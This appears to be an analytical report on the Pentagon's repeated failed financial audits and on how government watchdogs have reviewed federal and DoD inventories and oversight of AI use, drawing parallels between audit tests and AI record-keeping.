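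The department also struggles to match its records with the Treasury's and to reconcile transactions between its own units. Its accounts at the US Treasury, which work rather like bank accounts, hold an estimated $1 trillion. More than 50 defence agencies and programmes share one of these accounts, and DoD could not support its opening balance for the year. When the navy buys parts from another DoD unit, the sale and the purchase should cancel out in the combined statements. If the two sides have recorded different amounts, a difference remains, and an auditor can't tell which side is wrong.

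The remaining accounting weaknesses are more specialised. Auditors found inadequate calculations behind DoD's $108 billion estimate for cleaning up pollution and disposing of hazardous items. Five other weaknesses affect the spending process, from receiving the yearly budget to recording unpaid bills. In all of these areas, auditors often found missing, incomplete or inconsistent documents.

### Old findings, issued again

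Of the 2,485 notices auditors issued in fiscal 2025, 1,911 were repeated from earlier years and 574 were new. Auditors had issued 622 of the notices, a quarter of the total, every year from 2018 on. DoD had set no date for fixing the problems in 929 notices. Auditors had also classed 17 of the department-wide weaknesses as scope-limiting, meaning the weaknesses kept auditors from doing the work needed for an opinion. The department had resolved one of the 17.

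Some things improved. In 2023 the air force's general fund closed its weakness on its balance with the Treasury, making the air force the first service to do so on any of its statements, according to AFLCMC's *DOD Makes Incremental Progress Toward Clean Audit*. When the 2024 results came out, Mike McCord, then the chief financial officer, said that the department had "turned a corner" in understanding and addressing its problems, as Lopez reported in *DOD's 2024 Audit Shows Progress Toward 2028 Goals*. A year later Hurst was less confident, writing that DoD would not reach its goal "without a significant acceleration of its efforts", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails (another) audit, restates 2028 goal to finally pass*.

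Old computer systems explain only part of the delay. DoW OIG estimates that shutting down the systems already due for retirement would resolve at least 343 known deficiencies, or about one in seven of the notices. Many of the others concern permissions, receipts and reviews, and should be cheaper to fix than a ledger is to replace, though some may be hard to fix for reasons the count doesn't show. Still, a department that has received the same written finding eight times knows about the problem.

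### Which findings could bear on AI

The table sorts all 26 of DoD's weaknesses from fiscal 2025 by whether each has a counterpart in a list of AI uses. Weak control over logins has one, for example, but the weakness in how DoD estimates pollution costs does not. The inspector general does not sort them this way, and a few of the placements are debatable.

| Weaknesses in fiscal 2025 | Number | What concerns records in general | What concerns accounting alone |
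|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by the department, its units and its service organisations | 3 | Whether anyone checks that reported information is complete | Little |
| Access, segregation of duties, configuration, interfaces, security management | 5 | Who can see, change or delete a record, and whether it survives being moved | Little |
| Complete population of transactions | 1 | Whether a full list exists from which to draw a sample | Little |
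| Inventory, supplies, equipment and software, buildings, contractor-held property, F-35 parts | 6 | Whether items exist, where they are, who has them, and what the list omits | What they are worth |
| Outdated systems | 1 | Whether systems can produce reliable information | Whether they meet federal accounting standards |
| Unsupported adjustments | 1 | Changes to records without a documented reason | The amounts |
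| Leases | 1 | Little | How to value and report them |
| Budget, revenue, costs, bills owed, reconciliation of costs with payments | 5 | Missing documents | Nearly all of the rest |
| Treasury balance, pollution costs, transactions between government bodies | 3 | Little | Balances, estimates and cancelling entries |

Of the 26 weaknesses, the nine in the first three rows concern records in general, eight more partly do, and the last nine are specific to accounting. The Treasury balance is the hardest to classify, because comparing one's own records with an outsider's is useful in any audit. But the problem there was specifically an opening balance carried over from earlier years, and a record of AI use has no running total to carry forward.

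The information technology findings bear most directly on AI. When an employee's chatbot request is logged, the entry shows which account made it. An auditor can tell which person made it only if the agency has sound control over accounts, including those of people who have left. The agency also needs segregation of duties, so that someone who broke the rules in using the chatbot can't delete the entry. And if nobody tracks changes to the software, the system staff use a year later may not be the one the agency tested and approved.

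One asset finding, the weakness on equipment, comes close to an AI inventory because it also covers internal-use software, which DoD buys or develops for its own needs. Many AI systems fit that description. But accountants list software to value it, and a subscription to an outside company's chatbot may never appear among the assets. A department could get its software accounts right and still not know which offices use AI, or for what.

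The auditors made even the general findings in financial systems, some of them decades old, and in warehouses. A new AI platform that all staff reach through one login might have all of these faults. It might also have none, particularly if DoD connected it to the identity system it has been extending. The financial auditors had no reason to look, so finding out would require testing the platform's accounts, permissions and logs directly.

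## How clean audit opinions have been won

Auditors can report the same faulty routine every year, but they can't mend it. Mansfield (2026), in *Statement of Brett A. Mansfield*, reminded Congress that DoD's managers own the data and the auditors only evaluate them. (Mansfield is the deputy inspector general for audit.)

An audit finding can stop being a problem for an agency in four ways. Managers can show that the disputed item never belonged in the accounts. Auditors can merge the finding with another. Staff and auditors can check enough items by hand for the agency to get a clean opinion, though the finding stays on the list. Or someone can fix the cause. All four have happened at DoD, with very different effects on its records.

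### Leaving accounts out and merging weaknesses

By the end of fiscal 2025, DoD had resolved only one of the 17 scope-limiting weaknesses, the one on its Security Assistance Accounts, and it did so by leaving those accounts out of its financial statements. Most of the money for the security aid in these accounts comes from the State Department, and DoW OIG accepted the managers' case for excluding them.

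That may well have been the right decision, just as a unit's truck list should leave out a truck borrowed from another unit. But the decision was about where the accounts belong, and it didn't require anyone to find a missing receipt or tighten a control. An auditor who examined the same accounts now might run into the same problems.

Merging is harder for outsiders to interpret. Mansfield said that the fall from 26 weaknesses to 14 in fiscal 2026 "stems from consolidation, not resolution". If auditors replaced the five weaknesses in computer controls with one called "information technology", the total would drop by four even if the same people still had access to the same systems. Auditors can have good reasons to merge weaknesses, because one neglected routine often causes several findings. A merged weakness may be harder to close, since managers have to fix all its parts.

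### Counting by hand

The Marine Corps got its clean opinion mostly by counting, but it had first replaced an old accounting system in October 2021 with the Defense Agencies Initiative, which 30 DoD components were using by late 2024. It then went through a single audit covering two years, which gave its staff more time to correct errors in the records before the auditors had to reach an opinion.

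The auditors could not rely on the corps's controls, so they tested the figures directly. Their work covered 70 site visits and 26 million assets, and included long physical counts of military equipment and ammunition. According to Khan, the corps also had to produce large volumes of documents to support its transactions, its balances and the adjustments it made while preparing the statements.

This is allowed because, as DoW OIG points out, auditing standards require auditors to understand an organisation's controls but not to rely on them. A figure supported by a receipt is sound even if a marine spent two days looking for the receipt. Counting also has practical benefits. In 2019 DoD's chief financial officer credited the department-wide audit with helping the Defense Logistics Agency fill about 59,000 back orders worth $287 million.

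A count, however, describes a single day. Suppose a unit with 40 trucks makes 20 truck moves a year, and its clerks forget to record one move in every 20. Auditors who count all the trucks in September will catch the mistake, and the unit will correct its list. By the following September the clerks will probably have forgotten another. Unless the routine for recording moves changes, the unit needs a full count every year to keep its clean opinion. The Marine Corps received its third consecutive clean opinion in February 2026, and three of the seven material weaknesses its auditors still report are in its computer systems.

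### What the army and navy repaired

The army has put more effort into the systems themselves. It ran more than 1,300 business systems in 2019 and now runs about 200, according to Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026). Each closure removes logins that somebody had to control, and usually some connections where records could get lost. In June 2026 the army also began using Army Fiscal Frontline, a dashboard that combines data from many systems and shows officials the army's spending transaction by transaction.

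The army tracks its property in one system and its maintenance in another. When officials compared the two, they found duplicate truck records that staff had created by typing the letter O instead of a zero. Someone looking only at the maintenance records would have had little reason to doubt a duplicate. Officials also found buildings whose recorded measurements had extra zeros, which can distort how much repair money a base receives, and stock still on the books that units had already used.

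So far the army is better at finding these errors than at preventing them. It is correcting the duplicates throughout the service, but it has yet to reach its goal of using machine learning to flag such mistakes before they distort the accounts. A simpler fix might be a maintenance system that rejects any serial number missing from the property list, or scanning serial numbers instead of typing them.

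The army's estimates of its environmental and disposal costs are a better example of a finished repair. The army says it closed 23 of the 24 audit findings on costs tied to its assets in fiscal 2025 by documenting the whole process, adding controls, and tightening the rules for manual entries. The auditors no longer report a weakness in this area for the army's general fund, although the department-wide weakness was still open at the end of the year.

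The navy has concentrated on closing systems through Operation Cattle Drive, which looks for obsolete, insecure or unauditable systems to shut down or combine. The navy estimates that closing 11 of them could save more than $100 million between 2020 and 2026. In January 2026 it announced that its last commands had moved to its main accounting system, Navy Enterprise Resource Planning.

DoD's central system for identities and logins might do more for the audit than any of these closures, because poor control over access is one of the department's most widespread weaknesses. If 30 systems each have their own list of users, 30 administrators have to act when an employee leaves, but only one has to if the systems share a central list. DoD expects the Defense Logistics Agency's adoption of the system alone to save between $200 million and $250 million over five years. But the central system covers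 only about a tenth of the major financial systems so far, and auditors had closed none of the five weaknesses in computer controls by the end of fiscal 2025.

Progress of this kind is slow to show up in audit results. A House subcommittee, with help from GAO staff, graded the services on fiscal 2025. It gave the army an A for the age of its systems and an F for whether they met federal financial requirements. All four services got an F for closing notices of finding, meaning auditors had closed fewer than half of each service's notices from the previous year. DoD officials responded that the grades reflected old processes, not the department's current priorities.

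A new system does not always bring a better routine. In a Department of War article, Mansfield said that when DoD components install a new system, they modify it to match their existing procedures, "negating the value of the system investment". When an old system closes, the evidence in it can disappear if nobody looks after the data. DoW OIG published an audit in November 2025 of how DoD manages the data left behind.

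### The plan for 2028

Repair is slow, and DoD has a deadline. After the eighth failed audit, in December 2025, Hurst promised a "revised strategy", Breaking Defense reported. DoD will still rely on controls that work, but elsewhere it will try the Marine Corps' approach on a far larger scale.

In the past, each unit worked through its own findings. In March 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of Joint Task Force Audit to direct the work centrally. The task force was ordered to win clean opinions, shut down old financial systems, and use AI, automation and data analysis as much as possible. The Department of War audit page also lists an integrated financial system with sufficient internal controls as a goal.

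For fiscal 2026 the auditors planned to concentrate on four large items in the accounts:

- stock, including spare parts and ammunition;
- property such as buildings, vehicles and software;
- the balance with the Treasury;
- transactions between government bodies.

Stock and property alone come to $1.3 trillion. DoW OIG said auditors would visit every significant installation to count stock and check its condition. More than 300 staff from the Defense Contract Audit Agency are also checking stock in warehouses around the world, according to Newsroom America. Hurst said they were closing gaps like the one over F-35 parts. The audit agency is part of DoD, so its counts can help the department correct its records, but the independent auditors still need their own evidence.

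DoD is also cutting the number of separate financial statements. Hurst told Vincent that 25 opinions would become eight. The inspector general's office, counting only unclassified units, puts the change at 22 to seven. A new Defense Working Capital Fund will combine the business-like funds of the military departments, the Defense Logistics Agency, the US Transportation Command and some smaller agencies. DoD wants a clean opinion on this fund for fiscal 2027 as a trial run, and one on the whole department for fiscal 2028. Fiscal 2028 ends on 30 September, and the law requires the opinion by 31 December. That leaves three months, and the Marine Corps took more than four to get its fiscal 2025 opinion, which came in February 2026.

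Hurst argued that producing fewer financial statements would reduce complexity and make it easier to share lessons. It would also leave outsiders with fewer statements to examine. In fiscal 2025, 13 units produced separate statements only because DoD's managers required them, and auditors reported 41 material weaknesses in those units. DoD now plans to keep only the statements that a statute or OMB requires. Auditors will still examine the other units as part of the department-wide audit, but an error that would be material in a small agency's accounts may be immaterial in a department with $4.65 trillion of assets.

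Even the army may lose its separate opinion. Its working capital fund stops producing its own statements in fiscal 2027, and Khan's list of the separate audits the inspector general plans to continue omits the army's general fund. Vincent, however, reported that major entities such as the military services would keep separate reviews. The army's comptroller, Marc Andersen, told Reuters he expects the army to be "part of the overall opinion" in 2028.

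### AI as an audit tool

The department says it has invested $200 million in automation and in AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The tools work on data in the War Data Platform, a central store that grew out of an older one called Advana. Databricks software copies in records from the systems that hold most of the financial data. Palantir's Foundry then matches transactions and checks that each one has arrived accurately and completely. According to The Straits Times, the department also uses tools from xAI and some of its own to automate reconciliations and paperwork. Officials hope AI will help them answer auditors' requests for documents faster.

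Reconciliation suits software well. Suppose the navy records a $1.2 million purchase of parts on 3 May, and the Defense Logistics Agency records the sale of the same parts on 9 May under a different reference number. A clerk might take an hour to match the two entries. A program can compare amounts, dates and descriptions across millions of entries and leave the clerk only those it can't match. GAO estimated that DoD's wider use of Advana, which pools data for analysis, helped the department avoid at least $5.5 billion in improper payments between 2020 and June 2023.

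But the platform holds only what other systems send it. Software can't match an F-35 part that nobody recorded, and two records that agree may both be wrong. Hurst told Vincent that DoD could not repair and modernise all its systems in two years, so the data will keep coming from systems where too many people can change a record. Moving the records to a better platform does not show who changed them beforehand.

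The platform also needs controls. An auditor would want to know who can change the matching rules, which pairs a person reviewed, and whether anyone can reconstruct why the software matched two entries. If an AI tool assembles the file that supports a payment, she also needs to be sure that it retrieved an existing invoice rather than generating one.

Financial auditors normally have no reason to examine how staff use AI, but they may at DoD, because an AI tool that helps produce a figure in the financial statements becomes part of what they are auditing. DoD's audit could therefore lead to some of the most thorough outside testing of AI in the department, even though DoD does not have to list these tools publicly.

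### Is it only a matter of time?

Hurst told Reuters that "passing the audit is ultimately a time problem", because AI allows auditors to test more data. On this view, evidence for most of DoD's figures exists, and the department has failed because it could not find and check it all before the year's audit closed. If so, more people and faster tools should be enough. In a graphic about the audit, DoW OIG (2026) gave the goal as "Passing the audit, not perfection". Hurst wants to fix the material weaknesses eventually, but he told Vincent that the immediate focus was validating the data behind the statements. For the next two years, the department will not treat material weaknesses as a main measure of progress.

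He is probably right about physical things. Enough people with enough time can count the parts in a warehouse, even those that never reached the books. But if nobody wrote down the reason for an accounting adjustment in 2019, a faster search won't find it. The auditors may be able to support the balance in some other way, though that takes judgment as well as time.

GAO doubts that a method that worked for the small Marine Corps will work for the whole department. Khan warned that the volume of transactions in the larger services could make detailed testing difficult, but volume alone may not be the biggest obstacle. If an auditor has a complete list of similar payments and the same routine produced them all, the sample she needs from ten million is not much bigger than the one she needs from ten thousand. DoD's payments come from many systems with different faults, and its lists are incomplete,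 so she may need a separate sample for each system and extra work to find missing payments. The trained staff this work needs may also be hard to find. DoD expects to spend $1.7 billion supporting the audit in fiscal 2027.

Khan also questioned what DoD will neglect in the meantime. The plan puts off work on important controls for at least two years, while the president has asked Congress to raise the department's budget by 44 per cent. Weak controls make fraud easier to commit and to hide, and Khan said that pressure to pass the audit could encourage people to cut corners. DoD reported that 15 of its units had left fraud risks out of their risk assessments. GAO had also found that earlier plans for reaching a clean opinion lacked interim steps and dates. As of May 2026, DoD had said that it would develop new performance indicators, which it will need because it no longer wants its progress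 judged by the number of weaknesses.

The inspector general's office accepts the new method but shares some of these worries. Mansfield called it a way to validate balances while serious weaknesses persist, but warned that it "cannot replace strong internal controls". DoW OIG added that the testing would not necessarily fix the weaknesses behind the figures.

DoD and its critics largely agree that the department should both pass the audit and fix its controls, but they differ over what would happen if it passed first. DoD says it would repair the controls afterwards, and it has a reason to, because counting everything each year is expensive. GAO worries that the work on controls would stall. The Marine Corps gives that concern some support, since the service still has material weaknesses after three clean opinions. Either way, a clean opinion won mainly by hand in 2028 would be poor evidence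 that DoD could keep track of anything the auditors had not counted, including its use of AI.

### The same methods on a list of AI uses

If GAO found that a civilian agency's AI inventory left out 50 uses, the agency could use any of the four methods to produce a list with no known omissions, but an auditor would learn very different things from each list.

The agency might start by showing that 15 of the 50 were research or ran on national security systems, which OMB's rules leave out of the inventory. If so, the list was right to omit them, but the public would still know no more about those 15. DoD's exemption has the same effect for an entire department.

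The agency might then, also within the rules, merge another 25 under the common uses that OMB lets agencies report in bulk, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings. An auditor could confirm that the agency uses AI for drafting, but she could not use that single certification to find a particular office and ask what it does with the tool. If one of the 25 was drafting refusal letters and had begun to influence who was refused, nobody reading the list would notice.

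A search by hand would probably find most of the missing uses. Staff could visit each office, check the software on its computers, read its contracts and ask people what they do. This would be cheaper than counting ammunition, but the results would go out of date much faster, because people can start using a chatbot in a minute, whereas buying a truck takes a contract and a delivery. Past chatbot use also leaves nothing to see in the office, so the visitors would depend heavily on people's answers, which auditors treat as weak evidence. A yearly sweep might be good enough for the list an agency publishes each year, but it would not help an auditor who wanted to know whether an office had broken the rules in March and stopped in April.

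To fix this, the agency would have to change how AI uses get onto the list. For example, it could give a team access to an AI service only after the team had registered what it would use the service for. Each new account would then have an entry, and an auditor could take 30 accounts and look for each one's registration, just as she looked for receipts for truck transfers. If she found all 30, she could trust the rest of the list more and check less of it the next year. She would still miss an employee who used a personal account on a phone, or a team that registered a tool for summarising reports and later used it to rank job applicants.

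## Watchdog reviews of AI inventories and AI oversight

An auditor can run that test only where an agency has built registration into its systems. Since 2022, watchdogs have mostly had to work with whatever AI lists already existed. Their reviews are the most direct evidence on whether agencies can keep track of their AI. Most come from GAO and a few from inspectors general. Nearly all of GAO's reports on the subject share the main title *Artificial Intelligence*, so they are easiest to tell apart by date.

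Besides failures of existence and completeness, watchdogs have found failures of accuracy, where entries omit required facts or get them wrong. They have also found offices that contribute to the same inventory without agreeing on what counts as AI, so nobody can say for certain whether an entry belongs or a use is missing. A reviewer can check much of an inventory's accuracy with only the inventory and the rules for filling it in. Checking completeness requires searching for unlisted uses, which few reviewers have done.

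### DoD's first AI inventory

DoD does not have to publish an AI inventory, but Congress asked to see one in December 2020. Lawmakers were worried about poor coordination among the department's many AI programmes, so they gave its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center 120 days to list every AI activity, with its funding and partners. The centre delivered the list in April 2021, and GAO examined it in two reports the next year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published in February, reviewed AI for weapon systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published in March, reviewed DoD's AI strategies and the inventory itself.

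The list had 685 entries: 232 from the army, 215 from the navy, 80 from the air force and Space Force, 33 from the Marine Corps and 125 from the rest of the department. Each entry was a budget project or line item that included some AI work, so one entry might cover several systems, or none yet in use. Research and development money paid for 602 of them and procurement money for the other 83.

The centre had compiled the list largely from machine-readable budget justifications, the documents that explain to Congress what each sum is for. It left out classified programmes and operations and maintenance because their justifications were not machine-readable. Officials could not estimate how many AI activities they had missed. Operations and maintenance money covers day-to-day running costs, and an office would probably have used it to pay for an AI subscription, so the list was likely to be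 weakest on the everyday uses that staff policies try to govern.

The centre compiled its AI list from DoD's budget justifications, which makes an unusually direct link between the department's money and its AI records. The link to the failed audits is weaker, because auditors could not form an opinion on what DoD owns and has spent, whereas budget justifications are requests for money. The problem GAO described was how little of the department's AI the justifications covered.

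The new method found far more AI activities than the old one. DoD organisations had reported 135 in the information technology budget for fiscal 2021, and the centre's list contained those and 550 others. Part of the gap comes from the budget rules, which excuse organisations from reporting technology embedded in weapons, and part may come from a broad definition of AI. Even so, the gap gives a rough idea of how much a department can leave out when a list depends on what each office has to report.

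GAO also surveyed 39 DoD organisations and found that they had no consistent way of defining, identifying, tracking or reporting AI. AI is hard to count in any case, because it is usually part of another system. The centre sorted its entries into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", but DoD considered the definitions and examples too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot check how the centre applied them.

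According to GAO, the budget documents did not describe a project's AI well enough to show whether it was for combat or logistics, or what share of the project's cost went to AI. DoD could not work out its total AI spending from the list of projects. GAO judged the data reliable enough for the limited purpose of showing how projects were spread across budget accounts and major weapons.

In the March review, GAO measured the list against its standards for internal control in government, which call for managers to use complete, accurate and current information. Because those standards cover everything an agency manages, including money, they give some support to the idea that an AI inventory needs the same kind of record-keeping as a set of accounts.

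### The difference between a plan and a tested list

In 2022, GAO asked DoD only for a high-level plan that would lead to a complete AI inventory. The centre was building a tool to hold the inventory on Advana, the data platform DoD also uses for its finances, and intended to refine it over two to three years. But the contractor's roadmap stopped at December 2021 and gave delivery dates without showing how long each task would take. The official in charge of the project had warned that the second version might also give Congress incomplete information.

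GAO now marks that recommendation as "Closed – Implemented". After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, OMB asked DoD for a plan to capture its AI investments. DoD's response included a roadmap with requirements, activities, milestones and estimated completion dates, which GAO accepted as meeting the recommendation's intent. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. GAO's closure note covers only the roadmap, so it doesn't show whether DoD followed it.

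A plan for an inventory states who will do the count, where they will look and when they will finish. An auditor can judge whether the plan is sensible, but she cannot use it to check whether a listed item exists or whether an existing item is listed. For that she needs the inventory itself, and someone other than its compilers has to test it in both directions. GAO was right to close the recommendation because DoD had done what GAO asked, but the closure does not mean that anyone had verified the inventory.

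Six of the seven recommendations from that review are now closed, each largely on the basis of documents: a strategy, guidance for reviewing it each year, a process for setting performance measures, two roadmaps and a memorandum on terminology. One roadmap was for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared AI development platform that DoD later abandoned in favour of other tools.

In September 2023, DoD issued a memorandum to establish common terms for AI, and GAO closed its recommendation on the subject. But when GAO followed up on *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its December review of DoD's AI workforce, it noted the memorandum and found that the department's plans still used inconsistent terms. DoD's staffing plan for 2024 and 2025 referred to an "innovation workforce" and to "digital talent", both of which include AI specialists along with other people.

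### What DoD could count in 2026

DoD now has a count of AI use cases as well as budget accounts. Officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 2026 put the number of use cases at 378 as of February 2026. The officials work for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which succeeded the joint centre and has principal responsibility for DoD's AI. They had used the data available, were seeking more, and thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

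The 685 were budget accounts and the 378 are uses, so the drop does not mean that DoD uses less AI. The 378 are about a tenth of the roughly 3,600 uses in the latest civilian inventories, but the two counts follow different rules. Neither comparison can be used to estimate what DoD has missed. Nearly five years after the first list, the office that keeps the count did not regard it as complete. To their credit, officials told GAO so, and a total with that warning is more useful to Congress than one presented as complete.

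GAO also examined a few of the entries more closely. Between June and August 2025, it surveyed ten DoD components, including the military services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, about one AI use case each. The use cases ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI. GAO wanted to know how far the components were applying "responsible AI", the department's approach to keeping AI safe, lawful and trustworthy.

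EconoTimes reports that four of the ten respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's tenets of responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks. It also reports that every component had taken at least one step to govern its system. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had started to provide for oversight activities, though this too is evidence only about guidance.

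According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps responded that the department's responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force responded that it could not see enough of the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. An auditor would run into both problems too.

GAO pointed out that ten cases cannot represent all 378. The answers were also only staff members' accounts of their own systems. But staff had little reason to claim ignorance that reflected badly on them, so their unfavourable answers are probably more reliable than their favourable ones.

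### The offices in charge of DoD's AI

Somebody has to collect the entries for an inventory and follow up with the offices that send none. At DoD, responsibility for AI has moved several times. The department set up the joint centre in 2018 and merged it in 2022 with three other bodies, including the office that ran Advana, to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI office).

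The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) began as a review of how the office made policy and how it bought and developed AI products. The evaluators found so much unfinished policy work that they covered only policy and left products and services to a possible later review. The report therefore covers documents about responsibility and does not include tests of any AI system or list of AI systems.

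The office's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. A more detailed instruction on DoD's AI activities and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy were also still drafts. More than 60 directives, memoranda and other official documents still assigned duties to the four bodies that no longer existed, and the two draft policies dealt with only six of these documents. The AI office and DoD's chief information officer disagreed about who was responsible for "digital infrastructure" because they understood the term differently. To test whether DoD had followed one of the 60 documents, an auditor would first have had to find out who was now responsible for the duties it assigned.

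The AI office objected to part of this, arguing that the lack of a formal plan was not holding DoD back because a working group was already carrying out the strategy under implementation guidance. It still supplied an approved plan before the inspector general published the evaluation in November 2024, and the evaluators closed that recommendation. They classed the other recommendation, on the charter and the instruction, as "resolved", meaning that managers had agreed to act or proposed a remedy. They would close it only after checking the published documents.

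DoD published the charter the same month, and Federal News Network described it as a crucial step in defining the office's role. In August 2025 the department moved the AI office down a level, from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to the under secretary for research and engineering, and ordered another update of the charter. Only one recommendation from GAO's March 2022 review is still open, which is for DoD to issue guidance on who does what when its organisations work together on AI. The AI office had planned a directive on this but had not published it when the office was moved.

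The October 2026 review shows the same pattern. DoD's Responsible AI Working Council, the standing group where components discuss such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, four components had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. Bot Mutiny reported that the Joint Staff, for instance, had trouble coordinating its share of the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

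Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the AI office's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the others during the restructuring. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

If three people divided the 378 known uses equally, each would have 126 to check. The department's design does not require them to check every use, since the AI office writes the guidance and the components carry it out, but it leaves the centre with very little capacity to find out whether the components have done so. The division also has a mixed job. Officials told GAO that it speeds up the adoption of AI by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also removing policy barriers.

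The standard is also changing. Under DoD's January 2026 strategy, responsible AI should rely on models without usage-policy limits that might restrict lawful military work, and the AI office must revise existing guidance to match. Anyone reviewing a system from 2025 will have to establish which version of the policy applied to it.

GAO made two new recommendations in October, calling for a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. DoD agreed to both by email, and both remain open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

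The workforce recommendations go back to December 2023, when GAO found that DoD could not fully identify its AI workers or the posts that needed AI skills. The department normally defines a workforce and then marks its members with codes in the personnel systems. For AI, it had described the work roles and identified some of the occupations, such as computer scientists, but it had not assigned responsibility or set a timetable for the remaining steps, which included entering the codes.

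DoD later planned to code the roles by September 2026 and finish the work by the end of March 2027, though it said it would need more money. As of September 2025, GAO had heard nothing further. A reviewer could use a count of AI specialists to find out whom to ask about the systems DoD builds, though not which staff use a chatbot. The specialists would be much easier to list than the uses of AI because they are already on the payroll.

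### What GAO found in the civilian inventories

The best-known finding on civilian agencies comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2023 report on 23 agencies, which found that only five of 20 inventories were comprehensive. GAO counted an inventory as comprehensive if it gave full information about each use listed. The other 15 left out required facts, such as a use's stage of development or whether the agency could release the entry to the public, or got some of them wrong. An agency could therefore have been among the five even if it had left most of its uses off its inventory.

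The 20 agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal 2022, of which only about 200 were in operation. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI, a rare case of overcounting. The three remaining agencies reported no uses of AI, which a reviewer could verify only by searching the agencies for unreported systems.

GAO recommended that the 15 agencies correct their inventories. All 15 recommendations are still listed as open, but the latest notes on them date from August 2024, so they don't show whether agencies have made corrections since. The notes show how GAO weighs agencies' claims. The Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy, and GAO left the recommendation open. The Department of Transportation provided an inventory that followed the previous year's instructions, and the Department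 of Veterans Affairs provided one that still lacked required information.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a July report on generative AI, covered the next two rounds of inventories at 11 agencies. The agencies reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. GAO's checks included looking for duplicate and missing entries and confirming with the agencies which uses involved generative AI. It judged the inventories reliable enough for a general overview of the number and kinds of uses reported. That standard suits a report on trends, and GAO did not present its judgment as proof that the lists were complete.

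The Department of Energy and NASA, however, listed fewer uses in 2024 than in 2023. Their officials attributed the drop to a clarification of what counted as research and development, which the inventory rules largely exempt. NASA had reported some generative AI in 2023 but reported none in 2024, the only one of the 11 agencies with none that year. The same clarification may explain this change, since NASA scientists could have kept using the same tools after the inventory stopped listing them. The size of an inventory is therefore a poor measure of how much AI an agency uses, even when everyone follows the rules.

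Many entries also describe planned uses, which the inventory is meant to include. Of the 282 generative AI uses, 84 had got no further than a statement of need, and agencies were still buying or developing another 75. An auditor who asked to see one of those 159 systems at work would often find nothing, even though the entry was correct.

Newer reviews found better accuracy at one department or more. In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Reviewers found much less in place at the Small Business Administration, a far smaller agency.

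### The fraud-detection pilot that was missing

The Small Business Administration posted its first AI inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline, and in May GAO criticised it for not consistently following the reporting rules. In September the SBA's inspector general reported that the agency had not convened its AI governance board, finished an AI strategy or written a policy on generative AI, according to FedScoop. The inspector general also identified an AI use missing from the inventory.

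This was a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January, which federal contracting documents called a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", and in July it announced that it was expanding its work with the company. Inventories are supposed to include AI pilots, but the published inventory omitted this one even though it was publicly known.

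The inspector general also thought that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. Their case could depend on whether the model's output is a principal basis for decisions about a borrower or only prompts an investigator to look. If an agency leaves a use off its inventory, the public also can't see whether the agency considers that use high-impact, and so can't question the decision.

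The inspector general made six recommendations, including that the agency set up a process to collect AI uses from all its offices and update the inventory at least once a year. The agency agreed to all six. The inspector general will close them when managers provide evidence that they have acted.

### Few reviewers search for what is missing

The table sorts the faults in these lists by audit test and shows how each one came to light.

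| Audit test | Faults | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Two civilian inventories for fiscal 2022 listed systems that were not AI | The agencies later reclassified them |
| Completeness | DoD's 2021 list omitted classified work and anything funded from operations and maintenance | DoD officials told Congress |
| Completeness | DoD's 2026 count of 378 uses is probably too low | DoD officials told GAO |
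| Completeness | The Small Business Administration omitted its fraud-detection pilot | The agency's inspector general reported it |
| Accuracy | 15 of 20 civilian inventories had missing or wrong facts | GAO compared entries with the reporting rules |
| Accuracy | DoD's 2021 entries did not show what the AI was for or what it cost | GAO and DoD officials described the limits of the budget documents |
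| Shared definition | 39 DoD organisations had no consistent definition of AI | GAO surveyed them |
| Shared definition | A clarified definition of research cut the totals at Energy and NASA | Agency officials explained the drop to GAO |

Two of the three findings on completeness are admissions by the people who made the list. The Small Business Administration is the only agency where a watchdog identified a particular use that had been left out. The scarcity of such findings is weak evidence of how many uses are missing, since a reviewer who checks only the entries can't find omissions. The evidence on accuracy is much stronger, and it is mostly unfavorable to the early lists and somewhat more favorable to later ones.

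Reviewers have reasons to check the inventories rather than search agencies for unlisted AI. GAO can compare 20 inventories with one set of instructions in a single report, whereas a search would mean visiting 20 agencies. The rules also give GAO a firm standard for judging a blank field but a much vaguer one for judging an omission, as the dispute over research shows. Until agencies settle what counts as AI, officials can answer many claims of omission by arguing that the item never belonged on the list.

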